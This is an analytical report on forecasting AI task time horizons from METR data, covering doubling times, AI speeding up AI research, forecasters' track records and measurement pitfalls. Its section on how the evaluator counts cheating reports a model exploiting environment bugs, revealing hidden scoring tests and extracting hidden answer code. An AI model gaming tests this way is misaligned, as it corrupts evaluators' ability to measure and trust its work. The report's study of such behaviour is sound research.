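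The gain from reinforcement learning could end sooner. Suppose a company's training budget quadruples every year and 5% of it goes to reinforcement learning at first. If the company multiplies that spending by ten each year, the share rises to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. Another tenfold increase in the fourth year would bring the spending to nearly twice the entire budget. If the tenfold increases were making horizons double every four months, the doubling time should lengthen within about a year of that point.

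Horizons would climb at the old pace from a higher level, rather than fall back to the old trend line, because the company keeps the gains it has already made. If the doubling time lengthens from four months to seven in the middle of 2027, the horizon reaches about 260 hours at the end of that year and 850 hours at the end of 2028. The unbroken trend would reach 400 hours at the end of 2027, which is less than twice as long, so the slowdown could still be hard to see in the data after six months.

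In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who expect AGI soon, also expect progress to slow as growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers slows, before accounting for any help from AI. They initially found that quantitative progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario, and in July they raised this figure to about 75%.

### What would speed it up

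AI's help with AI research is the main reason to expect faster growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argued in 2025 that AI would probably automate a substantial part of this research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons have now reached that length, and METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the most direct outside evidence on whether AI is automating that much of the research.

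According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their estimate of a doubled pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, applies to well-specified tasks.

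The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses give results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The 1.4 figure seems more relevant to a forecast of the public frontier, which any company can set.

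*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current speed-up only, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate from that share that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, and they have since moved their dates forward.

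It is harder to judge how far to trust the assessment. Anthropic said it made redactions because the evidence could help other developers, and METR says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is consistent with the assessment, finding it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. But METR wrote the review during the same investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

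The published scores also allow a less dramatic reading, in which some or all of the recent rise is a one-time jump. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump when the Mythos models arrived and a slope afterwards 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump raises every later horizon by the same factor without changing the doubling time, whereas a steeper slope shortens it. Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration is obvious, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. Scores from unreleased models make that explanation hard to sustain, but METR's public horizon series doesn't include such models.

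If a faster pace carried over fully to public horizons, it would shorten the four-month doubling time in proportion. The results below start from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026.

| Pace compared with the unbroken trend | Doubling time | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.1 months | 810 h (4.9 work months) |
| 1.4 times | 2.9 months | 1,000 h (6 work months) |
| 2 times | 2 months | 4,100 h (2 work years) |
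| 3 times | 1.3 months | 41,000 h (21 work years) |

The longest horizon in METR's plausible range for one company is thus 50 times the shortest. The values in the last two rows would also require a sharp change in the public series.

### Whether the speed-up can last

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger increase in research labour. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms, and AI has mainly sped up the work on algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Several months of faster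 progress will also have used up the easier ideas, so Cotra's rough guess for the present is a tenfold increase in labour. Anthropic's staff report about twelvefold, though self-reports could easily be too high.

Cotra's last step matters most for a projection because it implies that a fixed amount of help from AI cannot sustain a faster pace. Whitfill and colleagues' version of the compute model that includes researchers has the same implication. In that model, the long-run speed of algorithmic progress depends on how fast research labour grows, not on how much of it there is. If AI multiplied a company's research labour by ten and then stopped improving as a researcher, the company's progress would speed up and then gradually slow down again. For horizons to keep doubling at a faster pace, AI's contribution has to keep multiplying.

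To assess whether acceleration will continue, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three links. First, more capable models supply more research labour, and this link now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. Second, that labour has to produce more research even though compute limits experiments. A twofold speed-up without matching growth in compute is evidence against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, which some economists hold, but a bottleneck could still appear later. Third, the extra research has to produce more capable models, and Davidson's view of this link has changed only a little. Davidson concludes that acceleration may or may not continue, but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if it does not.

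According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That would favour the faster rows, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers the later compute shortage that Davidson has in mind.

### If each doubling takes less time than the last

Growth is faster than exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. This could happen because research speed compounds, or because longer tasks may stop requiring many new skills. An agent that can plan a month of work, keep track of it and fix its own mistakes might need to learn little more to handle two months. If so, each doubling would take a smaller gain in effective compute than the last, even if research never sped up.

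*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that AGI would have an infinite horizon, meaning that it could complete tasks of any human length, though not necessarily every task. A horizon with a constant doubling time keeps growing but is finite at every date, so the doubling time must shorten at some point if AGI in this sense arrives. This argument gives no reason to expect the shortening by 2028, however, and Lifland and colleagues report that people disagree strongly about how much shortening to expect.

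The limited evidence from shorter tasks suggests the opposite, that doublings get harder as horizons lengthen. Fithian found that doublings above 30 minutes were harder than those just below it, and the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests that each successive doubling needed more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this in their forecast, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. But METR has since reported a horizon of about a work week, and the evidence from shorter tasks tells us little about tasks that take months.

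The arithmetic is simple enough to try. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours on November 20, 2026, the next doubling takes 4 months, and every doubling after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and so on. The first n doublings together take

4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

However large n becomes, this sum stays below 40 months, so infinitely many doublings fit in before late March 2030. To find the horizon at an earlier date, solve for the number of doublings completed after t months:

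n = ln(1 − t/40) / ln 0.9

At the end of 2027, t is 13.35 and n is 3.85, which gives a horizon of 40 × 2^3.85, or about 580 hours. At the end of 2028, t is 25.35 and n is 9.53, which gives about 30,000 hours, or 15 work years. The next table varies the rate of shortening.

| Each doubling is shorter by | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 h | 3,200 h | never |
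| 5% | 470 h | 6,900 h | July 2033 |
| 10% | 580 h | 30,000 h | March 2030 |
| 20% | 1,200 h | infinite | July 2028 |

The infinite values are a product of the formula. Training runs and experiments take time, which would interrupt the sequence of ever-shorter doublings long before the horizon became infinite. The column for the end of 2027 is more useful. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon is less than one and a half times what the unbroken trend gives, and close to the 520 hours implied by a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. METR could not reliably distinguish these three cases even with tasks long enough to measure them. A result near 400 hours at the end of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against a curve that reaches 15 work years by the end of 2028.

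## Recording what each camp predicted and what horizon it thinks AGI requires

A measured horizon can favour one camp over the other only if both wrote down their predictions beforehand. Few people did, and nearly all who did were forecasting 2026. The insiders mostly forecast the 50% horizon and the generalists forecast the 80% horizon, so their forecasts are hard to compare directly.

### Forecasts of the 50% horizon

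On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She revised it seven weeks later in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR's staff answered an informal poll in late 2025. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, traders bet on the best horizon at the end of 2026. An older Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, covered models released by the end of August. Manifold's traders belong to neither camp, but their odds give a useful baseline.

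| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Best result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold traders | late 2025 | models released by August 2026: median about 9 h, 15% chance of 16 h or more | about 17 h |
| METR staff | late 2025 | end of 2026: 68% chance of more than 16 h, 29% of more than 32 h | about 40 h |
| Cotra | January 14, 2026 | end of 2026: median 24 h, 20th to 80th percentile 15 to 40 h | about 40 h |
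| Manifold traders | early 2026 | end of 2026: 53% chance of more than 20 h, 14% of more than 40 h | about 40 h |
| Cotra | March 5, 2026 | end of 2026: more than 100 h | about 40 h |

Everyone who forecast before February expected a shorter horizon than METR reported. They all relied on the same few measurements, so their four misses are closer to one miss than to four independent ones. GPT-6 Astra's horizon could also be as short as 20 hours, in which case the forecasts made that winter for the end of 2026 were about right.

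The METR poll was small. Only 12 people answered the question about 16 hours and 10 answered the one about 32, and about half the respondents were technical researchers. Their answers suggest a median a little above 20 hours. The longest published horizon at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, so METR's staff expected nearly three doublings in about a year, or one every four months. METR's headline doubling time was still seven months. The staff also had doubts about whether they could measure the result, and on average gave about a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable number.

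Cotra was cautious in January because the predictions Cotra had made a year earlier for 2025 benchmark scores were too optimistic for every benchmark except one in mathematics. For 2026, Cotra started with the long-run trend and added a little in case the recent speed-up was real. The 40 hours at the upper end was a guess at the true horizon, because Cotra expected that METR couldn't accurately measure one that long.

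Cotra then revised this forecast because of Opus 4.6's results. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours.

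Astra's 40-hour horizon puts the January median 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess at least 1.3 doublings too high. If the trend holds and the horizon reaches 50 hours by the end of the year, the two forecasts will have missed by about the same amount in opposite directions. Cotra had warned against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but still raised the forecast by two doublings within weeks of that estimate. The March figure is harder to score than the January one because it has no range and refers to the true horizon, whether or not METR could measure it.

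### The curve in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* published a graph of the 80% horizon in April 2025, and how accurate the forecast looks depends on which version of the curve one grades. The forum user tdko read the graph's fastest line as predicting 4 hours at the end of 2025, and in August 2025 called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against that line. The line was too steep, since the best 80% horizon had reached only 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026.

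Lifland and Kokotajlo found that horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, so progress that the graph showed taking 12 months took 18. But they had drawn the graph incorrectly. The pace was 1.04 times that of a central trajectory from the model behind the graph. The 1.04 figure is the fairer test of their model, but readers in 2025 had only the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer test of what they told the public.

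Horizons are one of several measures in their overall grade, which they put at 65% of the scenario's pace in February and 70 to 90% in August. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are only indirect signs of what AI can do in practice. On uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' own research, progress had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that the companies' revenue, a measure of practical value, had since overtaken the prediction.

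### What generalists have forecast

The only published horizon forecasts from superforecasters appear to be their answers to two questions in the spring 2026 LEAP survey. They forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 and the year in which a model would first succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert 8 hours or more. The table gives the medians published by the Forecasting Research Institute.

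| Group | 80% horizon at end of 2026 | 8-hour tasks at 80% | AGI, if it arrives by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 h | 2028 | 2047 |
| Experts | 3.4 h | 2030 | 2050 |
| Public | 3 h | 2037 | – |

The superforecasters expected the 8-hour mark two years sooner than the experts did, but even their date of 2028 looks late. Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, which is 1.4 doublings short of 8 hours. The frontier would reach 8 hours in late October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, in February 2027 if it doubles every seven, and in September 2027 if it doubles every twelve. Most panellists probably answered before METR published the Mythos result, and some might have answered differently if they had seen it.

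Other sources add little. In Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, which follows a Metaculus question, traders gave an 86% chance that some model would reach a 3-hour horizon at 80% reliability during 2026, and Mythos passed that mark in May. Metaculus' *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* covers only Anthropic models of about Claude Opus 4's size, so it does not track the frontier. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* is about a different benchmark. In it, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the original superforecasting research, objected that a summary of another LEAP survey made superforecasters sound more bullish than they were.

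There seems to be no superforecaster median for the 50% horizon, or for any horizon at the end of 2027 or 2028. Readers can't infer one from the superforecasters' AGI date of 2047, because that date is compatible with almost any horizon in 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters' and domain experts' answers to 38 questions from a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, all of which had resolved by mid-2025. It found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI progress.

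### How long a horizon automated coding needs

A forecaster who uses time horizons to date AGI, or a milestone on the way to it, has to decide how long a horizon it requires. Almost all the published estimates of that length come from the AI Futures Project and are for its Automated Coder milestone, an AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose.

*AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with METR's 80% horizons and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and uses them to estimate how much effective compute would produce such a system. It then simulates when a leading company will have that much. The simulation allows for slower growth in compute and staff, AI's help with research, and horizon doublings that become easier or harder as horizons lengthen.

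The guess about the required horizon rests on very little evidence. When the model came out in December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators, asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether one of 100 years would be needed. His median estimate was then three years. In April 2026 he cut it to one year, citing how impressive Opus 4.6 was.

The next table shows how much the choice matters. It starts from Mythos's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026 and assumes steady doubling.

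| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Reached at 4 months per doubling | Reached at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 4.7 | December 2027 | February 2029 |
| 1 work month | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| 1 work year | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3 work years | 10.9 | December 2029 | September 2032 |
| 100 work years | 16.0 | September 2031 | September 2035 |

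Cutting the requirement from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the unbroken pace. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved about a year and a half, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Most of that change probably came from other revisions he and his colleagues made at the same time, including a cut in his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The mid-2028 date is also a year earlier than the table's date for a one-year requirement, because their model lets growth speed up.

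Opus 4.6 affected this forecast both by extending the measured trend and by lowering the horizon that the trend has to reach. Lowering the required horizon can be legitimate, since a shorter one may be enough if a model turns out more useful than its horizon suggested. But that judgment rests on an impression, and a forecaster who lowers the requirement after each impressive model will see the date move closer even if horizons grow exactly as expected. A checkpoint should therefore record the required horizon along with the forecast, so that any later change is visible.

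Even if AGI required an 80% horizon of 100 work years, as in the bottom row of the table, steady doubling every seven months would reach it in 2035, and doubling every twelve months would reach it in 2042. A generalist who expects AGI in 2047 or later therefore can't justify that date just by requiring a longer horizon on tasks like METR's. They have to expect the trend to slow drastically or AGI to depend on something that such tasks don't measure.

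### Whether a long horizon is needed at all

Cotra's March post gives an argument for a much shorter requirement. A one-hour task such as finding a single bug is nearly impossible to divide, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and one that takes years usually has to be divided among many people. Most long software projects may therefore be bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks or less. If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size, with some acting as managers and assigning pieces to the others.

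Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since people on a large project rely on a shared understanding of the whole that isn't recorded in the task tracker. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could complete without that understanding might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than any human team would, so the approach could still work for a surprisingly large class of projects. A colleague of Cotra's at METR has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, rather than how long one person would need. If that is the better measure, horizons measured in solo time could start to rise sharply from about their current length without agents becoming much more capable.

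A required horizon is nearly meaningless without a description of the tasks, because the kind of task matters as much as its length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations in which agents with only moderately sophisticated scaffolding completed software tasks that would take people months to years. The results were easy to check, and demonstrations don't establish a success rate. Still, the requirement of one work month would already look close to met on that kind of work, while in August the AI Futures Project's forecasters continued to place the Automated Coder in the future.

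### Why the insiders rely less on horizons

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had conceded that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and they gave more weight to coding uplift. An uplift of 2 means engineers at an AI company work twice as fast with AI as without it. They extrapolate uplift minus 1, which is zero when AI doesn't help.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, that is 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

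This method is appealing because its endpoint is less uncertain, since an AI that can replace the coding staff must by definition speed up coding enormously. But its starting point is more uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported a typical uplift of 4 in April 2026, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Uplift minus 1 is 75 times larger at 4 than at 1.04, a difference of over six doublings, or more than two and a half years on Kokotajlo's assumptions. Few people would defend 1.04 as a best guess, but the present time horizon is not nearly as uncertain as the present uplift.

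Lifland and colleagues combined uplift, horizons and a third method based on company revenue, and found that the three gave similar dates, which they took as mildly encouraging. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would have been. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also avoids horizons, on the grounds that they are too poorly defined to settle whether each doubling gets easier. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's.

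The table shows how the team's median dates for an Automated Coder moved before the November update. The last column includes the 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Forecaster | Before April 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) |
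| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

Lifland's and Halstead's ranges extend past the date when the median superforecaster expects AGI. So as recently as August, two of the three forecasters gave at least a 10% chance that AGI would arrive that late or later.

In November all of them moved a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to 2027. Lifland's median for the easier Automated Coder had been January 2030, so this was a shift of more than two years in under three months. Lifland and colleagues said the largest reason was METR's assessment that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. They used several methods to reach the new date.

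| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent rise in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
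| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's assessment | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The last method discards every simulated future in which AI had not sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. At most 4% of the August runs were that fast, so the method keeps only a small set of extreme futures, which reach the milestone early, as expected. When the team also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

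The first four methods do not extrapolate time horizons. The last does depend partly on them, because the team's model uses horizons as one of three measures to estimate what an Automated Coder requires. Most of the methods rely on Anthropic's own data or on METR's reading of it, so a mistake there would shift several of the dates together. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the old model failed highly preliminary. Estimates of AI's contribution have also changed a lot. In February the team's uplift estimates were far behind *AI 2027*, and by November METR's figures implied a speed-up five months ahead of it.

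### Why generalists discount a long horizon

The best record of the generalists' reasoning is *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Ten superforecasters and eight specialists in AI forecasting estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had achieved certain results.

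| Assumption | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 20% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 18% | 20.5% |

Participants in both groups agreed that they would learn little from a score above human level on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems that take about a day. Many expected AI to saturate it by 2027. One participant pointed out that the problems are few and fixed, so developers will train towards them even without meaning to, and an AI could do well without acquiring skills that transfer. Another thought that greatly speeding up research depends on novelty and open-ended planning, which RE-Bench hardly tests.

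Both objections also apply to METR's time horizons, though to a lesser degree. The task collections behind them are much larger than RE-Bench, and TH2 includes some open-ended tasks. But the collections are mostly software tasks with clear goals and checkable results, which make it easy to train towards a benchmark.

The month-long project is the closest any generalist has come to naming a required horizon. It more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate and brought them almost level with the specialists, whose estimate barely changed. This suggests that the generalists don't reject long horizons as evidence, and that they care a lot about whether the work is open-ended. But an 18% chance of a threefold acceleration is still far from expecting AGI. There were also only ten superforecasters, so a couple of people could have moved the median.

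Another reason for the discount is that the LEAP definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, from law to teaching. A system with a one-year horizon in software might satisfy it in only a few of them. Wording alone can also move such forecasts by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for when machines would outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated. The second milestone should closely follow the first, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents either think of a job as more than its tasks or had not thought the question through.

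Insiders share some of these doubts. In March Cotra gave only a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, because research also takes judgement and creativity, and AI still seemed worse at both than human researchers. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that current systems don't keep learning on the job as people do, and that they need far more data than people to learn a skill. An employee on a year-long project spends much of the year learning about it, and a benchmark task that begins with complete instructions barely tests whether an agent could do the same. But Kokotajlo suspects that AI could automate most AI research without matching people at either kind of learning, and then help to develop both.

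The superforecasters in the pilot also doubted that faster AI progress would quickly transform the world. They gave median probabilities below 0.5% for four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, while the specialists gave more than 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI progress, but the gap remained. The specialists mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits, technical obstacles and human intervention to hold back the effects even if AGI had arrived.

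## Judging whether a new measurement shows a break

In November 2025 the trend seemed to have slowed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the longest 50% horizon METR had published, 2 hours 42 minutes, but horizons had doubled only about every seven months since o3 came out in April. A month later METR added Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, which put the series back on a pace of about four months per doubling. That was also weak evidence, because the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*, and so included the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

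A horizon can deviate from the trend because AI progress has changed. Other possible explanations are that the tasks are too easy for the model, how the evaluator treated cheating, the choice of statistical model, or that the strongest AI models are missing from the series. It makes sense to check these other explanations in that order, since improving the curve fit won't help if the tasks could not measure the model.

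### Whether the tasks are long enough

METR calculates its 95% intervals by resampling. It draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each family and attempts at each task, and fits the curve to the resulting sample. It repeats this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the fitted horizons. If a model fails only a few long tasks, some samples contain hardly any of its failures, and the horizons fitted to them become very long.

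This explains why the interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval extends 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. At four months per doubling, the model could have been nearly five months behind its estimate or almost ten months ahead of it.

The early version of Claude Mythos was even harder to measure. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. That is why METR warned against relying on measurements above 16 hours. Someone who treated Mythos's 17 hours as an ordinary measurement would find half a doubling in the three months since Opus 4.6, or one doubling every six months. This would look like a slowdown, even though the cause was a shortage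 of long tasks in the test.

A figure beyond the reliable range is best treated as a lower bound. It can never establish a break, but it can rule one out if it is already well above what the slower trend predicts.

TH2 has longer tasks, but the same problem will return. If the trend continues unbroken, the frontier horizon will reach 320 hours in November 2027. Four human attempts at a single task of that length would take 1,280 hours, almost two thirds of a work year, so METR is unlikely to time people on many such tasks. By then the only results available may be a lower bound or a horizon based almost entirely on estimated human times.

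### How the evaluator counts cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same simple scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

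| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discard | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | – |

The top and bottom rows are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at the pace expected without a break. With the standard method, Sol looks slightly weaker than Opus 4.6, which came out more than four months earlier. If the cheating runs count as successes, Sol is far ahead of any forecast for 2026. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust.

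Counting a cheating run as a failure is reasonable for judging whether the model did the work it was given. It works less well for tracking a capability trend, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. METR adds that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats. If newer models cheat more, the standard method of counting those runs as failures will make measured horizons grow more slowly than ability, which will look like a break in the trend.

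OpenAI's models show a hint of this. Smith, in an AI-generated article for gentic.news, puts the horizon of the earlier GPT-5.4 at about 5.7 hours with the standard method and about 13 hours if cheating counts as success. The two methods differed by a factor of 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and by at least 24 for Sol. This evidence covers only two models from one company, and the source for the GPT-5.4 figures is poor.

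METR concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models, partly from other benchmark scores and partly from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model's risks, but Sol can't then serve as evidence that the trend has held, because METR relied partly on the trend to judge Sol's capabilities.

The simplest safeguard is to calculate the horizon twice, once counting cheating as failure and once as success. If both results fall on the same side of the checkpoint, the choice of scoring doesn't affect the judgment. If they fall on opposite sides, as Sol's would for almost any checkpoint in 2026, the model should not count for or against a break.

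### How much the result depends on the analysis

The same passes and failures can also give different horizons depending on the curve fitted to them. In March 2026 METR tried eleven alternatives to its usual curve. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The alternative that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model the same slope, which suggests that METR's data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each model.

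A few tasks can affect the measured horizon as much as the choice of curve does. Opus 4.6's horizon is 40% shorter when measured only on METR's private tasks, and almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, whose tasks are all public. On four RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half its attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at optimisation problems, and the task collection happens to contain several long ones.

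The human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise biases long horizons upwards, because the tasks labelled longest are more likely to have been overestimated and are probably shorter than their labels. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by about a third, although METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

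Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a year before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of one hour. The next table shows how quickly horizons doubled between the two models under four analyses of Opus 4.6. Sonnet's horizon is held at one hour in all four, because METR found that noise had little effect on the measured horizons of models before Opus 4.5 and that removing the public tasks usually changed a horizon by only 5 to 10%.

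| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time over the year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's usual method | 12 h | 3.3 months |
| Corrected for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 4.1 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 4.2 months |
| Private tasks, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 5.0 months |

All four are defensible, and they range from faster than the unbroken trend to slower than it. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times change by less than 10% however one treats the human times, but that finding concerns a trend fitted to many models over several years. An error of one doubling at the end of a series has little effect on a trend fitted to a dozen doublings, but a large effect on one fitted to three.

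Systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at the unbroken pace. This error cancels out when both measurements contain it, unless it grows with task length. A test for a break should therefore measure growth between models on the same tasks with the same analysis, rather than compare a new horizon with an old one that METR calculated differently.

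Nguyen and Fithian, who found the nearly flat range between 2 and 30 minutes, used a flexible curve and item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test taker's ability together. The largest corrections were to models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' corrected horizons fell outside METR's original intervals. For the strongest models the different curves nearly coincide, so the choice of curve is a minor worry for the current frontier, at least within the range that TH1.1 covers. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

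A more serious problem is that difficulty for an AI may not keep rising with the logarithm of human time on tasks longer than 30 hours. If a 300-hour task is barely harder for an agent than a 100-hour one, horizons will rise quickly through that range even though ability is improving slowly. If it is much harder, horizons will stall even though the pace of AI progress hasn't changed, and this would look exactly like a break in the trend.

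Item-response theory offers a way to tell the difference, because it gives each model an ability score without converting it into human time. On TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, once rescaled, track METR's published horizons almost perfectly. If horizons slow down on longer tasks while ability scores keep rising at their old rate, the likely cause is the relationship between time and difficulty. If both slow down, a real slowdown is more likely.

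More runs on the same tasks would help little with any of this. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, according to the version of METR's curve that uses the same slope for every model. The actual share is 83%, so greater precision has to come from more tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that TH1.1 does not independently confirm the trend found with the original collection, because the two share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs.

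### Whether the strongest models are in the series

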